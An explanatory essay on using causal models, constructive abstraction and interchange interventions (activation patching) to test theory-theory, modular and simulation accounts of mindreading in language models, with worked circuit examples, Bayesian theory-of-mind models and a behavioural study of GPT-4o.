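# Testing theories of mindreading in language models with causal models and interchange interventions

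## What is tested, and what an interchange intervention does

Mindreading is the capacity to represent and reason about other people's mental states, such as beliefs and desires. Philosophers and psychologists also call it folk psychology, mentalizing or theory of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that the only ones left are at the grocery store. Someone who attributes this desire and belief to Steve can explain why he has just gone out and predict where he is heading. Hardly anyone disputes that people do this, but cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about how they do it. The same question now comes up for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which can answer many questions about what a character in a story believes.

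The standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In its best-known version, a child watches a puppet, Sally, put a toy in one place and leave the room. While she is away, another puppet, Anne, moves the toy somewhere else. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, four- and five-year-olds have little difficulty naming the old place, while three-year-olds typically fail and often name the new one. The task is designed so that a child who just reports where the toy is gets the question wrong.

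A right answer doesn't show how it was reached. A child might name the old place because she has worked out what Sally believes, or because she has noticed that people go back to where they left things. The second route doesn't involve belief at all. A language model may also have seen the Sally-Anne story many times in its training text. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ask whether such models have learned a systematic solution or rely on superficial statistical association. They note that earlier studies mainly used behavioural tests, which do not reveal the mechanism. More stories help, since each new one can rule out a shortcut, but no number of stories can distinguish two procedures that give the same answer to every story.

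Four kinds of procedure are relevant here. Theory-theorists hold that people attribute mental states by applying mostly tacit knowledge about how minds work. That knowledge would include the principle that someone who missed a change still believes what she believed before, from which people can infer where Sally will look. Simulation theorists think people need little knowledge of this sort because they can use their own minds as a model. A chess player, for example, imagines being in her opponent's position, runs her own decision-making on that pretend input, and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent. Modular accounts propose a dedicated mechanism that matures early and handles only psychology. In Alan Leslie's version, this mechanism by default attributes to everyone a belief that matches reality, and a separate "selection processor" must suppress that default before a child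 can pass the Sally-Anne task. Behaviour rules link what a person has seen or done directly to what the person will do next, without attributing a belief. The rule "People look for a thing where they last saw it" is enough to pass the same task.

The theories of mindreading overlap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, classifies the modular account as a kind of theory-theory. It also objects that the name "theory of mind" assumes theory-theory is right, which makes "mindreading" the more neutral word.

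### One story for all four accounts

A single story, stripped down, will serve for every comparison. Someone puts an object in place $p_1$. Later someone moves it to place $p_2$. A character, the agent, either sees the move ($a=1$) or does not ($a=0$). Then comes the question of where the agent thinks the object is, and the correct answer is

$$
\text{answer} = \begin{cases} p_2 & \text{if } a = 1 \\ p_1 & \text{if } a = 0 \end{cases}
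$$

The places can be a basket and a box, or a drawer and a shelf. If the question is instead where the object really is, the answer is $p_2$ whatever the agent saw.

Any of the four accounts, in a version good enough to pass the test, gives exactly this function from $p_1$, $p_2$ and $a$ to an answer. The accounts differ on the steps between input and answer, which could involve, for example, a quantity that represents the agent's belief, a copy of the story without the events the agent didn't see, or only a record of where the agent last saw the object. To test the accounts, a researcher needs a way to specify these intermediate steps and a way to intervene on them.

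### Causal models and swaps

A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a function for each variable that determines its value from the values of other variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of a circuit small enough to work through by hand.

The circuit has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, each 0 or 1. The variable $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal and 0 if they differ. $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$. The output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. So the circuit outputs 1 when both pairs match, as in (0, 0, 1, 1), or both mismatch, as in (0, 1, 1, 0). Psychologists have tested children and animals on a version of this task that uses shapes and faces instead of digits. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons have not.

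A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. If a researcher sets $B_2$ to 1, it stays at 1 whatever the values of $A_3$ and $A_4$, and $C$ still compares $B_1$ with $B_2$. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention in which the constant comes from a second run of the same model. The researcher runs the model on a counterfactual input, records a variable's value, and then runs the model on the original input with the variable fixed at that value.

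Suppose the original input is (0, 0, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second does not, so $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 0$. The counterfactual input is (1, 0, 1, 1), which gives $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 1$ and $C = 0$. The intervention reruns the original input with $B_1$ held at 0, its value in the counterfactual run. $B_2$ is still 0 because the second pair has not changed. The two variables are now equal, so $C$ becomes 1.

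Neither input produces a 1 on its own, which makes the pair a demanding test. A system that ignored the swap would output 0, and so would one in which the swap carried over the counterfactual run's answer. Only a system that combines $B_1$ from the counterfactual run with $B_2$ from the original run outputs 1.

### When a small model describes a large one

So far the swap has happened inside the circuit, where the variables are labeled. A neural network contains a great many unlabeled numbers, so anyone who claims that it "does what the circuit does" needs to specify which numbers correspond to $B_1$ and what result would show that the claim is wrong.

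The definition in common use comes from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), which is not specifically about neural networks. One of its examples is an election with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. A detailed causal model has a variable for every voter. A coarser one sorts the voters into three groups and records only the number of yes votes in each group and who won. One can air an advertisement in either model. If the coarse model is a good one, airing the advertisement among the 99 voters and then adding up the groups should give the same result as adding up the groups first and then airing it in the coarse model. But it is unclear what forcing voter 3 to vote yes would correspond to in the coarse model, which has no variables for individual voters.

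In symbols, let $\mathcal{L}$ be the detailed, low-level model and $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level one. A map $\tau$ translates states of $\mathcal{L}$ into states of $\mathcal{H}$, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The condition is

$$
\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)
$$

for every low-level intervention $i$ that has a translation, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the low-level model after the intervention. Intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening.

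Constructive abstraction also restricts the form of the translation. Each high-level variable has its own set of low-level variables, no two sets overlap, and a separate map for each set determines the value of its high-level variable from the values in that set. Low-level variables that belong to no set are ignored. $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if the condition above holds under such a translation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes this as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and notes that it is particularly useful for AI models.

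Beckers and Halpern were strict because an earlier definition, by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, was too loose. It let two unrelated models count as abstractions of each other if the only permitted intervention was to do nothing and only one background situation ever came up. Tests of mindreading have a similar problem, because almost any high-level model will fit if a researcher tries very few interventions.

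Geiger, Harding and Icard also supply a small neural network for their circuit to describe. It has four inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, two rows of four hidden units, and one output $Y$. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(n)$ standing for the larger of $n$ and 0, the first hidden row is

$$
h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).
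$$

Write $u$ for $h_1 + h_2$ and $v$ for $h_3 + h_4$. The rest of the network then computes

$$
Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|u - v| - 0.99\,(u + v)\big).
$$

(The weights as printed lack the minus sign in front of 0.99. Without it the network goes wrong whenever both pairs mismatch.)

The alignment map assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, which counts as 1 when they are equal. It assigns $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$ in the same way, and $Y$ to $C$, which counts as 1 when $Y$ is 0 or less. The second hidden row has no counterpart in the circuit. Here is the earlier swap again, carried out in both systems:

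| Run | $(h_1, h_2)$ | $(h_3, h_4)$ | $Y$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual (1, 0, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, after the swap | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the researcher has overwritten $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from the counterfactual run and let the network finish. The result translates to $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$, $C = 1$. Swapping $B_1$ directly in the circuit gives the same values, so this test succeeds. A constructive abstraction has to pass this test for every combination of inputs. The 16 possible inputs give 256 ordered pairs of original and counterfactual for $B_1$ and another 256 for $B_2$, plus the cases where both change at once.

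### From a definition to a score

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the definition into a method for trained networks. It has three steps: writing down a causal model that might explain the behaviour, searching for an alignment between its variables and parts of the network, and checking the alignment with interchange interventions. They suggest taking candidate causal models from linguistics and cognitive science, as people testing theories of mindreading on language models have done.

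Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to the result. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace its intermediate sum with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3, or 12. The real experiment used a hard set of sentence pairs full of quantifiers and negations. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier built on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The swaps showed that the BERT network partly realised the tree-shaped reasoning of the causal model, while the LSTM showed no such structure.

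"Partly" needs a number. For a high-level variable $X$, write $\mathcal{H}^{X \leftarrow c}(o)$ for the output of the high-level model on original input $o$ when $X$ has its value from counterfactual input $c$, and $\mathcal{L}^{X \leftarrow c}(o)$ for the network's output, translated into the same set of answers, after the matching swap of activations. Over $K$ pairs of inputs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

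$$
\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[\, \mathcal{L}^{X \leftarrow c_k}(o_k) = \mathcal{H}^{X \leftarrow c_k}(o_k) \,\big]
$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. The score asks for less than the condition for abstraction does, since it compares only the final answers and lets differences elsewhere pass.

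IIA can fall well short of ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contains a toy network that is correct on all four possible inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%. The network and the causal model disagree on six of the 32 possible swaps (two high-level variables times 16 ordered pairs of inputs). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that behavioural testing is a special case of IIA. If the original and counterfactual inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing and the score is just accuracy.

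That paper is the fullest statement of the theory. It extends the earlier definitions to variables that a network spreads over overlapping groups of neurons, as trained networks usually do, and it uses the same definitions to describe many existing interpretability techniques. It also points out that networks are good subjects because researchers can measure and set every number inside them exactly. No one can take the belief a four-year-old forms after watching Sally leave the room and transfer it to the same child watching a different story.

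### Patching a transformer

To make the swap in a language model, researchers must choose a location inside it. These models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model, and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information only from earlier token positions to later ones. The rest of the layer works on each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines which token the model produces next.

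An interchange intervention on a transformer, which practitioners usually call activation patching, targets a layer and a token position. The researcher runs the model on the counterfactual story and saves the vector at that layer and position. Then the researcher runs the model on the original story, replaces the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one, runs the remaining layers, and reads the answer.

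The effect of a patch depends on the layer where it is made. Suppose the story mentions a box and the question comes at the end. If the researcher patches the position of "box" at an early layer, attention heads in later layers will carry the patched information to the end of the text. If the researcher patches the same position at a late layer, the heads may already have copied the original information, and the answer will not change. Repeating the patch at every layer and position produces a map of where a piece of information is held at each stage. Prakash and colleagues begin their study of belief tracking in this way. In one set of pairs, the question is about a character missing from the original story, so the model answers "unknown", while the counterfactual story includes that character. A patch that transfers the right information changes the answer from "unknown" to something like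 "beer".

A vector holds many things at once, and patching the whole vector moves all of them, so researchers often swap only part of it. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), for example, that part comes from a learned rotation of the activation space.

### Probing and steering

Other methods of looking for signs of mindreading inside language models can produce results that sound much like results from patching. One is probing, in which the researcher trains a small classifier to read a fact off the activations, for instance whether $a = 1$. If the classifier does well, the information is present. Geiger, Lu and colleagues argue that probing cannot establish whether the network uses that information, since a probe can succeed on a representation that plays no part in the network's behaviour.

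A second circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrates this, although they use it for a different purpose. It has the same four inputs, and a variable $D_1$ that checks whether $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal, as $B_1$ did. A second variable, $D_2$, computes the entire answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. The two circuits give the same output on all 16 inputs, and a probe trained on $D_1$ would predict with perfect accuracy whether the first pair matches. But swapping $D_1$ doesn't change the output, because nothing depends on $D_1$.

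It is worth working out what IIA this idle variable would get if someone aligned it with $B_1$. The first circuit's output changes after a swap exactly when the original and counterfactual inputs differ on whether the first pair matches. They differ in 128 of the 256 ordered pairs. In the other 128 the first circuit's output stays put too, so the idle variable "agrees" with it, and the score is 50%. A middling IIA can therefore mean nothing at all, and it is sensible to choose pairs in which the swap ought to change the answer, as Prakash and colleagues do. (With a complicated enough alignment map, even this second circuit counts as an implementation of the first, so there have to be limits on the maps that one accepts.)

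Steering intervenes on the network by adding a multiple of some direction in activation space to the residual stream. The direction is commonly the average difference between activations on two kinds of text. Adding the difference between stories with $a = 1$ and stories with $a = 0$ might well push a model's answer from $p_1$ towards $p_2$, which would be evidence that the direction affects the answer. But the researcher chooses the multiple, and a large enough one can put the network into a state that no story would produce. An interchange intervention on a single variable instead replaces the old value with one that the network reaches on some actual input. Because the replacement comes from a particular story, the high-level model predicts one answer for each swap, "box" or "shelf", which can be compared with the network's output.

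## Writing theory-theory and modular accounts as causal models

An interchange intervention can only test a high-level model that has been written down explicitly, and most theories of mindreading exist only as prose. To turn a theory into a causal model, a researcher lists what the theory says a mindreader represents, makes each item a variable with a set of possible values, and writes each law as a function that determines one variable's value from the values of others. The researcher then marks whatever the theory leaves open, because each open choice makes the theory compatible with several causal models. If the researcher fills a gap without noticing and the network fails the test, the researcher's assumption may be wrong rather than the theory.

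### The explicit-belief model

Theory-theory badly needs to be written as a causal model. Gopnik and Wellman, who had argued for the theory since the early 1990s, admitted in *Reconstructing constructivism* (2012) that it had suffered from "a central theoretical vagueness". Neither the representations that make up an intuitive theory nor the mechanisms that revise it had been clear.

According to theory-theory, an intuitive theory is a coherent, abstract representation of causes, often including hidden entities. People use it to predict what will happen and to work out what would happen if they intervened. In mindreading, the hidden entities are beliefs and desires. For Perner, in *Understanding the Representational Mind* (1991), the important thing to grasp about a belief is that it represents the world and can therefore be wrong. Bloom and German (2000) report that many scholars concluded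 from the false-belief task that children's understanding of the mind changes radically at around four.

For the one-move story this gives four items: where the object is, where the agent believes it is, what she wants, and where she will go. Call them $W$, $B$, $D$ and $A$. The values of $W$, $B$ and $A$ are places. $D$ is 1 if the agent wants the object and 0 if she wants something else. The laws are then

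$$
W = p_2, \qquad
B = \begin{cases} p_2 & \text{if } a = 1 \\ p_1 & \text{if } a = 0 \end{cases}, \qquad
A = B \ \text{ if } D = 1 .
$$

This is the explicit-belief model. $W$ gives the answer to "Where is it?", $B$ to "Where does she think it is?", and $A$ to "Where will she look?" The law for $A$ is the principle that people act to get what they want, given what they believe. The first gap is that this law does not specify $A$ when $D = 0$.

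The law for $B$ generalizes to any number of moves. After move $t$, $B_t = W_t$ if the agent saw the move and $B_t = B_{t-1}$ if she did not. Suppose a marble goes from the basket to the box and then to a drawer, and Sally sees only the first move. She believes the marble is in the basket at the start and in the box after each move.

Writing out the laws does not settle what $B$ holds. It could hold content, such as the word "box", or a pointer, here a number $K$ that is 2 if $a = 1$ and 1 if $a = 0$, which a later step uses to fetch $p_K$ from the story. Theory-theorists write about "Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket" and have never had to choose between these versions, since both give the same answer to every story. The versions give different answers only when someone copies the value of $B$ from one story into another with different places.

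A second character raises another difficulty. A mindreader might keep separate belief variables for Sally and Anne, both filled at the same time, or a single variable $B$ that it fills for whichever character the question names. Which model is used determines how many locations to look for in a network, and whether changing Sally's belief should leave Anne's unchanged.

Causal models of mindreading can also differ in when they compute $B$. A mindreader could update $B$ at every event in the story, or remember only the events and who saw them, then work out $B$ when the question comes. In a transformer, a belief computed during reading should be present at token positions inside the story. A belief computed on demand can appear only once the question has begun, so a search confined to the story would miss it.

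Two options for each of these three choices make eight causal models. All eight are theory-theory, and all pass the false-belief task.

### Theories that already come with equations

In *Intuitive Theories of Mind*, the psychologists Goodman, Baker and colleagues (2006) wrote two causal models of the Sally-Anne task, one for children who fail it and one for children who pass. The child who fails is a "copy theorist", who treats a belief as always a copy of the world, so $B = W$ whatever Sally saw. The child who passes is a "perspective theorist", whose model has an extra arrow from what Sally saw to what she believes.

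The perspective model is the explicit-belief model with two probabilities added. With probability $\gamma$, Sally believes the toy is in the new place even though she missed the move, perhaps because her sister told her. With probability $\varepsilon$, she wants something other than the toy and is equally likely to go to either place. This supplies the missing rule for $D = 0$, and Goodman and colleagues call it a simplification.

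A model of this kind also runs backwards, from an action to the mental states behind it. Suppose the toy has gone from the basket to the box, Sally did not see it, and she walks straight to the box. What does she believe? The priors that Goodman and colleagues use in their simulations have means of $1/6$ for $\gamma$ and $1/11$ for $\varepsilon$. Bayes' rule gives each combination of belief and desire a weight equal to its prior probability times the probability that it would send Sally to the box:

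| Sally believes the toy is in | Sally wants | Weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| the box | the toy | $\frac16 \times \frac{10}{11} \times 1 = \frac{20}{132}$ | 77% |
| the box | something else | $\frac16 \times \frac{1}{11} \times \frac12 = \frac{1}{132}$ | 4% |
| the basket | the toy | $\frac56 \times \frac{10}{11} \times 0 = 0$ | 0% |
| the basket | something else | $\frac56 \times \frac{1}{11} \times \frac12 = \frac{5}{132}$ | 19% |

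The probability that Sally believes the toy is in the box rises from 17% to 81%. Her belief and desire were independent before she moved, but they no longer are, because if she still thinks the toy is in the basket, she can't have wanted the toy.

The weights add up to $26/132$, so the perspective theorist gave what Sally did about a 20% chance. The copy theorist is instead surprised by the ordinary outcome, in which Sally goes back to the basket, and gave it a chance of only $\varepsilon/2$, or less than 5%. A failed prediction should therefore count more heavily against the copy theory. Goodman and colleagues showed 45 three- and four-year-olds one picture book in which the character looks in the old place and another in which the character "psychically" goes to the new one. Ten children changed their prediction between books, all after an ending that had surprised them, and all from the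 copy theorist's prediction to the perspective theorist's.

The fullest model of this sort is the Bayesian theory of mind of Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their standard example a student leaves his office to find lunch. He can see a Korean food truck nearby, but he walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this infer that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was behind the building. The model reaches the same conclusion by weighing every combination of beliefs $B$ (the initial $B_0$ and the updated $B_1$), desires $D$, percepts $P$ and situation $S$ against the observed actions $A$:

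$$
\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \;\propto\; \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S).
$$

From right to left, the factors are the prior, what the agent can see from where he stands, how seeing it changes his belief, and how he acts on the new belief. So $\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)$ corresponds to the law for $B$ in the explicit-belief model. Instead of using a coin flip to represent an agent with other plans, this model has the agent choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the action's expected utility and $\beta$ is a number fitted to people's judgements. The agent therefore usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one.

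Baker and colleagues compared the model's output with the average judgement of 16 people on 73 such scenarios. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a simpler version in which the agent always knows the true state of the world, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. But a heuristic that used only the agent's movements, with ten fitted weights and no mental states, predicted the belief judgements about as well as the full model (0.77). It did worse than the full model on desires (0.62) and in a second experiment where people had to infer what the agent had seen (0.61 against 0.91).

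Baker and colleagues present this theory as a claim about what people compute and leave open how they compute it. An observer could consider all combinations of belief and desire at once, or infer the desires first and then the beliefs. But an interchange intervention tests for a particular set of intermediate variables, which the theory does not specify. A network that failed the test might therefore still compute the right posterior in another way.

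It also matters whether the causal model is in the language model or in a separate program. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, used a language model to generate the hypotheses and likelihoods and a separate Bayesian program to compute the posterior. The combination did better than language models alone, even with small models that are usually poor at such tasks. But the program infers beliefs from actions, so the result is no evidence that the language model itself contains a causal model of that inference.

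### Testing GPT-4o for a general theory

If a mindreader has a theory, as theory-theorists claim, it should not only answer correctly but also apply the same laws whatever the story is about, both to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, turned this into a behavioural test of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

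In Muchovej and colleagues' first setting, a character named Jason is in the corner of a room. A closed box is next to him, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason has a possibly false belief about what each one holds. He likes both fruits or dislikes one. The nine possible combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three of desires make 243 prompts, each ending with the question of which container Jason would open. Muchovej and colleagues recorded the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket" and compared them with several rule-based models. One model weighs beliefs, desires and the effort of walking, as people are thought to do, and the others leave out some of these.

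GPT-4o agreed best with the full model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jason should open the box in 207 of the 243 prompts. He should cross the room to the basket only in the other 36, where he thinks the box has nothing he likes and the basket has something he does. A rule that always answers "box" is therefore right on 85% of the prompts. GPT-4o agreed better with the full model than with this rule, so it must have got some of the 36 right.

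The second setting has the same structure with different furniture. The character is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is action, romance or a mixture. Every prompt about fruit has a counterpart about films, so a system with one general theory should treat the two alike. GPT-4o again agreed best with the full model, but less closely than before. Its predictions in the first setting were also a poor guide to those in the second:

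| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The beliefs, from action and desires | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| The desires, from action and beliefs | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

In the last study, Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o within one setting at a time. They used Bayes' rule, much as in the Sally calculation, to infer mental states from GPT-4o's own action predictions, then compared these with the mental states GPT-4o inferred when asked directly. They also checked, more leniently, whether GPT-4o predicts an action when given the belief it inferred to explain that action, such as Jason's belief that the box holds only apples. On both checks and in both settings, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect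 agreement that a single causal model would produce. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind.

I would expect a person to show some unevenness too.

Fifty steps and an extra 85 minutes of waiting are different burdens, and someone might gladly accept one but not the other. The expectation of near-perfect correlation comes from the definition of a theory, and Muchovej and colleagues did not set out to compare GPT-4o with people. The failures within a single setting are harder to explain away because the burdens stay the same.

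None of these results show which variables the model computes internally. A network could compute $B$ and $D$ perfectly but use one rule to weigh walking and another to weigh waiting. Its action predictions would then match badly across the two settings even though its belief variable was intact, which would be consistent with the fairly high correlation for beliefs. Another network might use $B$ to predict actions but answer direct questions about beliefs through a separate mechanism, and so fail the last study. High scores would also be inconclusive, because a table with one entry for each of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires would predict every action correctly. Muchovej and colleagues could not distinguish these cases because they used GPT-4o through OpenAI's public interface, which returns token probabilities but not activations.

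### The selection-processor model

Leslie's modular account begins with a mechanism, whereas theory-theory begins with knowledge. *Core mechanisms in 'theory of mind'* (Leslie, Friedman and German, 2004) compares this mechanism to colour vision. Children get the concept of colour from their visual system rather than by theorizing, and a "theory-of-mind mechanism" supplies the concepts of belief and desire in the same way. Leslie (2000) gives the example of a mother who believes of a banana that it is a telephone. The representation has an agent (the mother), an attitude (believing), an anchor in the real world (the banana) and a content ("it is a telephone"). The agent is therefore a value inside the representation, but this doesn't determine how many such representations a mindreader keeps at once.

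The mechanism offers candidate contents, and the selection processor picks the most salient. Its default is the true one, because most everyday beliefs are true, and inhibition lowers that candidate's salience. In the one-move story the candidates are $C_T = p_2$ and $C_F = p_1$, with starting saliences $s_T > s_F$. Let $I$ be 1 when the agent missed the move and 0 otherwise, and let $k$ be the strength of the inhibition. Then

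$$
B = \begin{cases} C_T & \text{if } s_T - kI > s_F \\ C_F & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

If, for example, the true candidate has a salience of 3 and the false candidate has a salience of 2, a child with $k = 2$ passes the false-belief task because the true candidate drops to 1. A child with $k = 0.5$ lowers it only to 2.5, which is still above 2, and so names the object's real location.

In the models of Goodman and colleagues, the child's causal model gains an arrow between ages three and four, while here the structure stays the same and $k$ grows. Leslie and colleagues point out that children with better inhibitory control do better on the false-belief task, and that 15-month-olds look longer when someone searches in a place that doesn't fit her belief. Both findings are consistent with children having the concept early but finding it hard to use, although the correlation with inhibitory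 control would, on its own, also fit theory-theory if inhibition helps children apply a new theory.

The second candidate can be defined in two ways. Leslie and colleagues describe it as the place where Sally last saw the marble. If she watched the move, that place is $p_2$, so the two candidates coincide and inhibition makes no difference. If the candidate is instead the marble's first place, the outcome depends on $I$. Once $k$ is large enough, $I$ simply selects the first place or the second, as the pointer $K$ did in the explicit-belief model. Only a harder task can show how selection by inhibition differs from selection by a pointer.

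Leslie and colleagues use a false-belief task in which Sally has to put a piece of fish under one of two boxes and wants to avoid the one with a sick kitten. While she is away, the kitten moves to the other box. Sally will avoid the box where she thinks the kitten is, so she will choose the one where it really is. A false belief requires one inhibition ($I_B = 1$), and a wish to avoid something requires another ($I_D = 1$). There are two proposals for how these inhibitions combine.

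In Model 1, they act at the same time and cancel out. The predicted place is $C_T$ if $I_B = I_D$ and $C_F$ if they differ, the same comparison that the equality circuit made between its two pairs. Model 2 first selects the place where Sally thinks the kitten is, and then the wish to avoid it moves the selection to another box. With two boxes, the models always make the same prediction, but only Model 2 selects the place where Sally thinks the kitten is as an intermediate step. A researcher would therefore not find that variable in a network that worked like Model 1.

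Leslie and colleagues found two ways to separate the models by behaviour. One is to ask where Sally will *first* try to put the fish, after the child has said where Sally thinks the kitten is. The word "first" should draw attention to the false-belief location, but it can only help a child who works out the belief afresh, as in Model 1. Among four-year-olds who passed the ordinary false-belief task, 25% got the standard avoidance question right and 71% got the "first" version right. The other way is to add a third, empty box, so that there are two correct answers. Model 1 predicts a preference for the box where the kitten really is, and Model 2 predicts a preference for the empty one, which nothing has inhibited. Of the six-year-olds who passed the two-box task, 93% chose the kitten's real location. Adults tend to choose the empty box, but Leslie and colleagues leave open whether Model 2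 describes them. Anyone testing the selection-processor account on a language model therefore has to choose whether to write Model 1 or Model 2 as the causal model.

Neither model contains the claims that make the account modular. In a second chapter from 2000, Leslie argues that the concept of belief comes before any theory about when beliefs are false. This claim is about development, and a causal model of a finished system answering one question has no variable for how the system developed. The claim that the mechanism handles only psychology is easier to test, but testing it also requires matched stories that don't involve minds.

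## Writing offline simulation and mixed accounts as causal models

The explicit-belief model contains a law for how beliefs form, and the selection-processor model contains a mechanism for choosing between candidate beliefs. Simulation theorists think a mindreader doesn't need a component like these that is specifically about minds. In their view, anyone who can work out where a marble is from what she has seen can also work out where Sally thinks it is, by reasoning in the same way from what Sally has seen.

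The theory in its modern form dates from two articles of 1986, Robert Gordon's *Folk Psychology as Simulation* and Jane Heal's *Replication and Functionalism*. Alvin Goldman later defended it at book length in *Simulating Minds* (2006). Even before that, people were using the word "simulation" for so many proposals that Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, wanted to retire it, and they report that Heal agreed. A causal model therefore has to specify which of these proposals it represents.

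### Four commitments

In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues describe a case that shows what the theory combines. Sven believes that all Italians like pasta. He meets Maria and learns that she is Italian. On the simulation account, people predict whether he will say that she likes pasta by feeding the premises "All Italians like pasta" and "Maria is Italian" into their own inference mechanism, whether or not they believe them. The mechanism outputs "Maria likes pasta". Instead of adding this to their own beliefs, they embed it in a longer sentence and come to believe that *Sven* thinks Maria likes pasta.

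| Commitment | In the Sven case | In a causal model |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pretend input | Two premises that the mindreader need not believe | A variable $P$, separate from the full record of events $E$ |
| The mindreader reasons about it as she would for herself | Her ordinary inference mechanism | One function $g$ for her own view of the world, $W$, and for the agent's belief, $B$ |
| The reasoning is offline | She does not come to believe that Maria likes pasta | No arrow from $B$ to $W$ or to her own actions |
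| She assigns the result to the other person | "Sven believes that ..." | $B$ supplies the answer to questions about the agent |

A process can have some of these four features without the others. Someone who wonders what she would do if she missed her train reasons offline from a pretend input but assigns the result to nobody else. Nichols and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the psychologist Paul Harris about how we predict what Bill Clinton would say is the capital of California. We look up our own answer and assume that his is the same, which needs no pretend input. Evidence that a network has one of the four features is therefore not by itself evidence that it simulates.

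### The simulation model on the shared story

In the one-move story, $E$ contains two events in order: $e_1$, in which someone puts the object in $p_1$, and $e_2$, in which someone moves it to $p_2$. Let $g$ be the process that takes a list of events and returns the place where the last of them left the object. The model is then

$$
W = g(E), \qquad
P = \text{the events in } E \text{ that the agent saw}, \qquad
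B = g(P).
$$

$W$ is $p_2$ whatever the agent saw. If she saw the move ($a=1$), $P$ is the same list as $E$, so $B = p_2$. If she missed it ($a=0$), $P$ contains only $e_1$, so $B = p_1$. In the earlier story where the marble moves twice and Sally sees only the first move, her list ends with the box, so $g$ returns the box.

The explicit-belief model produced the same answers using the law that an agent's belief stays the same when the agent misses a change. Nothing in $g$ refers to beliefs. Sally's marble stays in the basket because $g$ leaves every object where the last event on the list put it.

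The rule for $P$ does mention the agent, though. It assumes that people see what happens in front of them but not what happens while they are away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such a "law of sight" among the laws that theory-theorists attribute to people. A simulationist could reply that we don't need this law either, because we can imagine standing where Sally stands and reuse our own vision to see what she would see. The equation for $P$ is compatible with both accounts. The equations also don't settle whether one mechanism computes $g$ twice or two mechanisms compute it once each.

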